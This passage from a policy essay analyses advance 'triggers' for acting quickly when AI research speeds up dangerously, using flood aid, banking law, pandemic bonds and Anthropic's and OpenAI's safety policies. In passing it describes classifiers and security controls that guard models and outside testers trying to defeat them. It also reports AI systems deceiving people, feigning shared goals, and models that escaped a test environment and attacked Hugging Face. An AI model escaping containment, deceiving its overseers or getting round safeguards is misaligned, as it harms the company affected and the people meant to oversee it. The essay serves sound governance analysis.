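The more serious limitation for the case for triggers is that the study mainly compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much less the same money would have helped 100 days later. *The importance of being early*, an earlier version of the study, stated in its abstract that acting even one day sooner near the peak improved welfare, but the published abstract omits this. The results on preparation offer a simpler argument for speed, since money that arrives after a flood can't help people move their goats out of its way. The payment may also have worked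 as a warning, and the researchers could not separate that effect from the value of the cash.

The program also shows what happens when a trigger is met before preparations are complete. The agency aimed to pay 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. Most of those it reached but didn't pay lacked a usable account with the one company under contract. If the agency had signed contracts with several companies before the flood season, it could have paid many more households without delay.

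Triggers work unusually well for floods because gauges can measure the water upstream days before it arrives. Nothing comparable gives early warning of developments at an AI company. The two-stage design could still transfer, because it let the agency take a cheap step on weak evidence a week before an expensive one.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic put its own trigger into effect. Its safety policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company had released every earlier model under ASL-2. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

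Anthropic began preparing one model earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that release to protect its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not it had established that the model needed it. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and expected to need practice to get them right.

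Claude Opus 4, the next top model, did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests. Some of the outside experts who tested it reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had still not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. But Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy also required the stricter protections when the company had not shown that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and did not come near the threshold.

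Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on. A policy that waited for proof would therefore have its longest recognition lag just when the danger was becoming real. Because Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to apply protections, it could protect the model on the day of its release, finish the evaluation afterward, and remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

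By then much of the work was done. Anthropic had trained classifiers, separate AI models that monitored users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked help with biological weapons. It had paid outside hackers to try to defeat the classifiers while they guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had fixed weaknesses found in testing. It had also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One required two people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take longer and a thief would be easier to catch.

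The case shows that a company can act on a trigger without first settling whether the danger is real. It is weaker evidence that the trigger caused the action, because Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results, and it described the step both as something its policy called for and as a voluntary precaution. The action was also a fairly small burden. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic still released its new model. A trigger that stopped the company from training its next model would put much more pressure on the people judging the test results.

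### A worked trigger for AI research

The design below illustrates one way a trigger for the start of a dangerous window could combine Karnofsky's suggestion of watching for acceleration directly, the two stages of the Bangladesh program and Anthropic's treatment of doubt.

| Part | The trigger |
|---|---|
| What people measure | Each month, the company calculates how fast its best internal models are improving on a fixed set of benchmarks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. An outside evaluator with permanent access checks the result. |
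| Threshold | The evaluator can no longer be 90 percent confident that progress is less than twice as fast as in that period. |
| Action | For 12 weeks the company starts no training run larger than its last one, and it moves a third of its research computing power to safety work. |
| Who must act | The company's chief executive, under the supervision of a named government official. |
| Default | The action begins seven days after the evaluator's report unless the official publicly cancels it. If the company doesn't deliver the data, the evaluator treats the threshold as crossed. |

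Requiring the evaluator to be confident creates a buffer. METR's estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If later estimates had about the same proportional uncertainty, the evaluator would lose the required confidence once the central estimate reached roughly 1.6. The October 2026 figures would therefore have activated the trigger, even though the central estimate was below two. Better measurement would narrow the buffer, which gives a company that wants to avoid early activation a reason to share more data.

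A readiness stage could start when the central estimate reaches 1.3. The company would choose its safety projects and rehearse moving the computing power, and the government would hire inspectors and give them security clearance. If the estimate later fell, none of this would have slowed the company's research much.

Some of the protections Karnofsky lists for his AI R&D tripwire would take so long to develop that starting even then would be far too late. They include security strong enough to resist a major intelligence service, a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, and a framework for international coordination. Companies and governments would have to start work on these well before any measurement changed.

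The next table gives rough estimates, in weeks, of how much time the trigger would save.

| | No trigger | Trigger, nothing prepared | Trigger, response prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mobilization | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Response lag | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| Usable time in a 26-week window | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| Usable time in a 52-week window | 20 | 39 | 45 |

The public waited sixteen weeks for METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July. With the trigger, the wait for a monthly measurement would average two weeks, and the table allows two more for the evaluator's analysis. Neither the sixteen weeks nor the four includes the time a speed-up takes to become large enough to measure, which would be about the same in both cases.

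The eight weeks for agreement is the midpoint of the six to ten weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the Commerce Department's order. The trigger cuts this to the official's seven days. The eight weeks for mobilization is close to the 60 days the IRS needed in 2008. The two weeks is a guess at how long a company would take to start projects it had already planned.

On these figures, a trigger set in advance saves 12 weeks of recognition and 7 weeks of agreement, even with nothing else prepared. Preparation saves another 6 weeks of mobilization. In the 26-week window, the trigger alone is enough for the response to arrive with half the window left instead of too late.

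The trigger saves less time when officials would act quickly without it. The Commerce Department apparently needed only days to act once the White House heard about the weakness in Fable, so a seven-day veto period would have saved little or no time. The trigger helps most when officials would otherwise hesitate, or when the response needs a power they don't yet have.

An official would need legal power to enforce the pause, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to grant it. The debate over that law has to end before the window opens. If the window opens in 2027 and the law takes two years, the agreement lag hasn't moved any earlier. A company could adopt the measurement, the threshold and its own part of the action much sooner, because it would need only its own consent.

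## How triggers fail

The trigger in the worked example for AI research would save 19 weeks only if the benchmarks showed the speed-up in time, the evaluator read them correctly, and the company kept to the rule once it became burdensome. Bank regulators, the World Bank and AI companies have all had triggers that fell short in one of these ways.

### Indicators that move too late

In 1991, after critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly in the savings and loan crisis, Congress wrote a trigger into US banking law. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. As a bank falls to lower categories, the steps regulators must take become harsher and harder to avoid, and can end with closing the bank.

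The law was largely untested until the financial crisis that began in 2007. Congress then asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), how well the law had worked. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers the 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period 270 of them had failed, and all 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, which Congress had hoped to prevent. The median loss was 28 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29 percent at the 25 banks that failed without ever crossing a threshold. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the trigger had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, too little to distinguish from chance.

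Capital gave a late warning because it falls only after a bank's borrowers stop paying and the losses reach its accounts. By then it was usually too late to save the bank. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters below the threshold, and only 30 of the 569 banks were open and off the regulators' lists of troubled banks at the end of the period.

Other indicators signaled trouble one to two years ahead. When the share of bad loans rose by one standard deviation, a bank's chance of failing within a year went from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. GAO also built a model that combined several indicators. For early 2008, its estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20 percent for banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, and 3 percent for healthy banks. A regulator who had acted on that estimate would have been in time. But if the estimate is accurate, four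 out of five banks with a 20 percent chance of failing will survive the year, so most of the interventions would have looked unnecessary.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds also paid out late, partly by design. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the bank wanted money that would reach poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds whose investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain criteria. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the criteria for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass after the outbreak began, and at least 250 people had to die in the countries the bank serves, including 20 or more in each of at least two countries. Cases in the countries the bank serves also had to be growing exponentially.

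COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020. The calculation needed two weeks of data, so the company that tracked the outbreak for the bank confirmed the result in a report dated April 16, eleven weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. By then the virus had killed almost 150,000 people (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*). The bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on April 27 and finished transferring the money by the end of September.

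In the bank's defense, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the global total, when the trigger was met, so by that count the money came early. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, and that other measures had shown a severe international crisis well before April.

Meenan suggests two reasons for the slow growth condition. Case counts jump around in the first weeks of an outbreak, so waiting gives a steadier picture. An extra condition also makes a payout less likely, which lowers the premium donors pay. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" and complicated for this second reason. The investors stood to lose if the trigger fired, and they wouldn't buy bonds on terms they disliked. An AI company that writes the conditions for its own pause has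 a similar interest in conditions that are met late.

The best remedy for a lagging indicator is to use an earlier one and accept more false alarms. In AI research, a run of indisputable discoveries would be a late indicator, like a fall in a bank's capital. The share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews might be an earlier one, like a rise in bad loans, but it could also increase without any danger.

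### What an alarm is worth

A trigger can fail by giving too many false alarms. Suppose the window has a 5 percent chance of opening in the coming quarter. The trigger detects 80 percent of openings, but it also goes off in 10 percent of quarters when the window does not open.

In 1,000 hypothetical versions of that quarter, the window opens in 50, and the trigger detects 40 of those. It also produces 95 false alarms in the other 950, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are real.

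Acting on an alarm is still worthwhile if 40 times the benefit of acting on a real one is greater than 95 times the loss from acting on a false one, so the benefit has to be at least about 2.4 times the loss. If acting in time might prevent a catastrophe and a false alarm sets a company back a few weeks of training, an alarm that is wrong 70 percent of the time is well worth acting on.

Whether to act on an alarm depends heavily on how likely the window was to begin with. If the chance of a window is 1 percent a quarter, only 7 percent of alarms are real, and acting on a real one has to do 12 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. At 20 percent a quarter, two-thirds of alarms are real, and the good needs to be only half the harm. Two people who agree on the trigger's reliability can therefore disagree about whether to act on it.

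False alarms would also be common. If the window did not open for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 57 percent. Each would make the next alarm easier to ignore. If the Sahm rule's 2024 signal had triggered a mistaken $200 billion payment, that might have had the same effect.

If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms but only about 10 of the 95 false ones. An alarm that passes both tests is then real 77 percent of the time. If the second test takes two weeks, there also has to be a plan for what to do while waiting for the result.

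The table compares three policies using invented figures. A 12-week halt after a false alarm counts as a loss of 12 units, one for each week. Preparing for a halt counts as a loss of 1 unit at every alarm, and starting a necessary halt two weeks late loses a quarter of its benefit.

| Policy | Net gain per 1,000 quarters if a timely halt is worth 24 | If it is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for 12 weeks at every alarm | −180 | 3,660 |
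| Prepare at every alarm, and halt only if the second test agrees | 327 | 2,631 |
| Halt at every alarm, and resume after two weeks if the second test disagrees | 483 | 3,555 |

When the benefit of a timely halt is only twice the harm of a false alarm, halting fully at every alarm does more harm than good, while both graded policies do more good than harm. This supports starting with steps that do little harm or are easy to reverse. When the benefit is ten times the harm, the full halt does slightly better than the graded policies, because the second test wrongly dismisses 8 of the 40 real alarms. Someone who thinks the alternative to a timely halt is human extinction has little reason to wait for confirmation.

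The table makes the graded policies look better than they are, for two reasons. If both tests rely on the same benchmarks, a flaw in the benchmarks will skew both results, and the second test will add much less. A halt may also be harder to reverse than it looks, since a company that stops for two weeks could permanently lose its lead. Preparation scores lower in both columns, but it is such a small burden that a company might actually do it.

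Anthropic has already replaced one automatic trigger with a graded one, according to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Originally, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have automatically required stricter protections. In October 2024, the company made this threshold a "checkpoint" that instead leads to more testing and faster preparation. In the current version, Anthropic says it may also be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding protections attached.

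Graded steps fail when the danger grows fast enough to skip some of them. The 1991 banking law set out increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital fell. GAO found that of the 270 banks that crossed a threshold and then failed, 40 percent had already fallen past the first step when regulators first used the law on them. Banks report their capital every quarter, and many collapsed in less than a quarter. An AI trigger with several stages would need measurements frequent enough to detect each stage.

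### Rules that loosen as they begin to bind

The people who would lose something by obeying a voluntary rule can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of its risk reports. The table shows changes that loosened or narrowed the policy, with the company's reasons.

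| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint, and the longest gap between full assessments tied to post-training improvements doubles to six months | Self-copying at that level doesn't need ASL-3, and frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | The company no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
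| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | For weapons, users who get around the safeguards are a likelier danger than theft |
| February 2026 | The company drops its commitment to pause if it can't put the required protections in place | Less careful rivals would carry on and set the pace |
| July 2026 | AI's contribution to research doesn't count as "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress is steady or slowing | A steady pace may simply continue |

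The May 2025 change came in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that staff had disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Anthropic may have been right about which thieves it needed to guard against, but when the standard took effect, the company chose the interpretation it could meet.

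The biggest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. In earlier versions, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate protections. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop hackers backed by a major government is now one of the industry-wide recommendations.

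Anthropic (2026) explained the revision in an announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but the results were inconclusive. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the higher-level protections alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

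Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the revision, explains how the old rule affected the people applying it. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to pause unilaterally, which could have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it grew.

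If he is right, a harsher response makes a trigger less reliable whenever the company that would suffer from the response also judges the test. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse met that standard, and he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to manipulate without them. The demands expected at the next levels had the opposite effect, leaving staff to either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not come soon.

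Outside reviewers were more divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report in which it admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it lower its protections if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They eventually decided that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep, and noted that Anthropic had left its existing protections in place.

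Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research since the revision. Under the current policy, this would commit the company to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but having to make that decision would bring back the agreement lag that the original commitment was supposed to remove.

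OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more encouraging, although it is hard to tell how much its trigger contributed. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards.

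*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI was accepting this substantial overhead under its safety framework while rewriting the framework, possibly to make it stricter. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) before continuing it.

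According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said in November that it too had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. But the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is better evidence that a company will stop after an embarrassing accident than because of a test score.

### Promises nobody made in 2020

To resist this kind of loosening, the essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people imagine what conditions they would have set a few years ago and act as if they had committed to them. It suggests that a cautious person in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of these things, or come close. The essay concludes that developers should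 stop until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed.

The argument is a good check on people who get used to each new warning sign, but many early conditions were poor guides to danger. For example, an ordinary coding assistant has "some degree of agentic capabilities." Karnofsky proposed in 2024 that a good tripwire should involve a plausible way for AI to cause harm, the potential for enormous damage, and protections hard enough to need advance preparation. He was thinking of events that could cost society more than $100 billion, a standard that an AI escaping from a toy container does not meet.

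Anthropic says much the same about its self-copying threshold, which it adopted partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, similarly describes coming to worry less about AI that spreads across the internet and more about AI that automates AI research, because once AI research is automated, nobody could confidently rule out any other danger.

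But if every condition is judged to have been badly chosen as soon as a model meets it, the conditions do nothing. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a real test environment and harmed a real company, which is much closer to what someone worried about AI in 2020 would have had in mind. The timing of a change is one way to tell whether a company is learning or backsliding. A company gains little by dropping a condition years before any model could meet it. Karnofsky defends the February revision partly on these grounds, saying that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal. But by his own account, the higher thresholds might have been less than two years away.

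### Making a rule harder to loosen

A stronger remedy is to deny those constrained by a rule control over it, as the banking law did. Regulators told GAO that the law helped state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to be lenient, because it gave them both the power and a procedure to follow. Many of those officials had no recent experience of closing a bank. The trigger acted too late to prevent losses, but it remained in force despite political pressure.

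A law would also address Anthropic's main reason for retreating, since careless rivals would have to stop too. Williams and Freund think that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

Until there is such a law, a company could at least make its policy slow to loosen. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and the company doesn't have to publish it until the day it takes effect. If weaker rules took effect six months after publication and stricter ones immediately, a company could not relax its policy in the middle of a six-month window. It would also be stuck for six months with any rule that proved to be a mistake. And it could still repeal the notice period unless that repeal also required six months' notice.

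### Dangers the rule does not cover

A trigger can also work as written and still miss the danger. The 25 banks that failed without crossing a capital threshold often had enough capital but ran out of cash, or depended on large depositors who could withdraw their money quickly. They included Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan association. On average they cost the insurance fund $443 million each, compared with $246 million for the failed banks that had crossed a threshold, mainly because they tended to be larger.

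The pandemic bonds paid nothing when Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. They covered Ebola only if at least 20 people died in each of two countries, and no second country reached that number.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions said the company was assessing the danger from cyberattacks but set no formal threshold for it. Williams and Freund noticed that the February 2026 version no longer mentioned this danger. Less than four months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of what hackers might do with them. Anthropic had not ignored the danger, since it had put safeguards on the public model, but anyone relying on the policy's list of thresholds would have been watching for biological weapons and automated research.

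Developers can also work around a threshold without being dishonest. Karnofsky says the push for ASL-3 security led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller, more routine fixes that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. A trigger based on a fixed set of benchmarks would create the same temptation. Researchers could focus on abilities that the benchmarks do not test, which would make progress look slower than it was.

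Some steering around thresholds is desirable. Banks often hold more capital than the law demands to stay well clear of the thresholds, and the extra capital makes them safer even if their only motive is to avoid regulators. But a lower benchmark score does not make an AI company safer if its models are improving in other ways.

No list of conditions will be complete, so the best remedy is to let people act when the rule does not require it. The World Bank had done this with a separate "cash window", donors' money that a committee could spend on outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' conditions. The bonds' automatic trigger released nothing for the Congolese Ebola epidemic, but the cash window paid out $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019. According to the World Bank, the money moved within days of the committee's approval.

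But people with discretion do not always use it. GAO found that regulators had put more than 80 percent of 252 of the failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically 631 days ahead. Regulators were much slower to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure.

Regulators' record was no better before the law set a trigger, which counts against the theory that the trigger caused this by making them wait for the law to tell them what to do. In 1991 GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a tripwire system tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress instead based the mandatory steps on capital, and twenty years later GAO again asked for an earlier trigger.

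### When judgment is better than a trigger

Judgment is better than a trigger when people can see more than the trigger measures and are willing to act on what they see. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 quarters, experts recognize 90 percent of openings and mistakenly see one in only 5 percent of other quarters. They would identify 45 real windows and raise about 48 false alarms, compared with the trigger's 40 and 95. If they always acted on these judgments, they would do better than any of the three policies in the table.

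Now suppose they lose their nerve half the time, whether the danger is real or not. The table compares them with the automatic halt, using the same invented costs and benefits.

| Who decides | Net gain if a timely halt is worth 24 | If it is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who always act | 510 | 4,830 |
| Experts who act half the time | 255 | 2,415 |
| Automatic 12-week halt | −180 | 3,660 |
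| Automatic halt with a second test after two weeks | 483 | 3,555 |

Hesitant experts still do better than the crude trigger when the stakes are modest, because they rarely stop research for nothing, but they do much worse when the stakes are high. The halt with a second test does better than the experts in both cases, even though they are better at recognizing danger. So whether to rely on a trigger or on judgment depends more on whether the experts will act than on how much they know.

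The evidence on that is mixed. Bank regulators waited for months, while the Commerce Department took days to block Anthropic's models.

A trigger is also a poor choice when nobody can say clearly what it should measure. Banks have to report their capital by common accounting rules, but Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice since February and admits that the beginning of rapid self-improvement has "proven difficult to operationalize." A vague threshold gives people something new to argue about during the window, and may make the agreement lag longer than if they had asked a trusted official to decide.

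Rules and judgment can be combined so that each corrects for the other's usual mistake. The worked trigger already requires an official who wants to cancel the response to do so publicly, which would make hesitation harder without forcing anyone to respond to an obvious false alarm. Officials could also be free to act before the threshold for any good reason, which would help with dangers the rule doesn't cover. This arrangement is weakest when there is a popular excuse for doing nothing. In a race with China, an official could cancel every halt by saying that the country couldn't risk falling behind, and many voters might agree.
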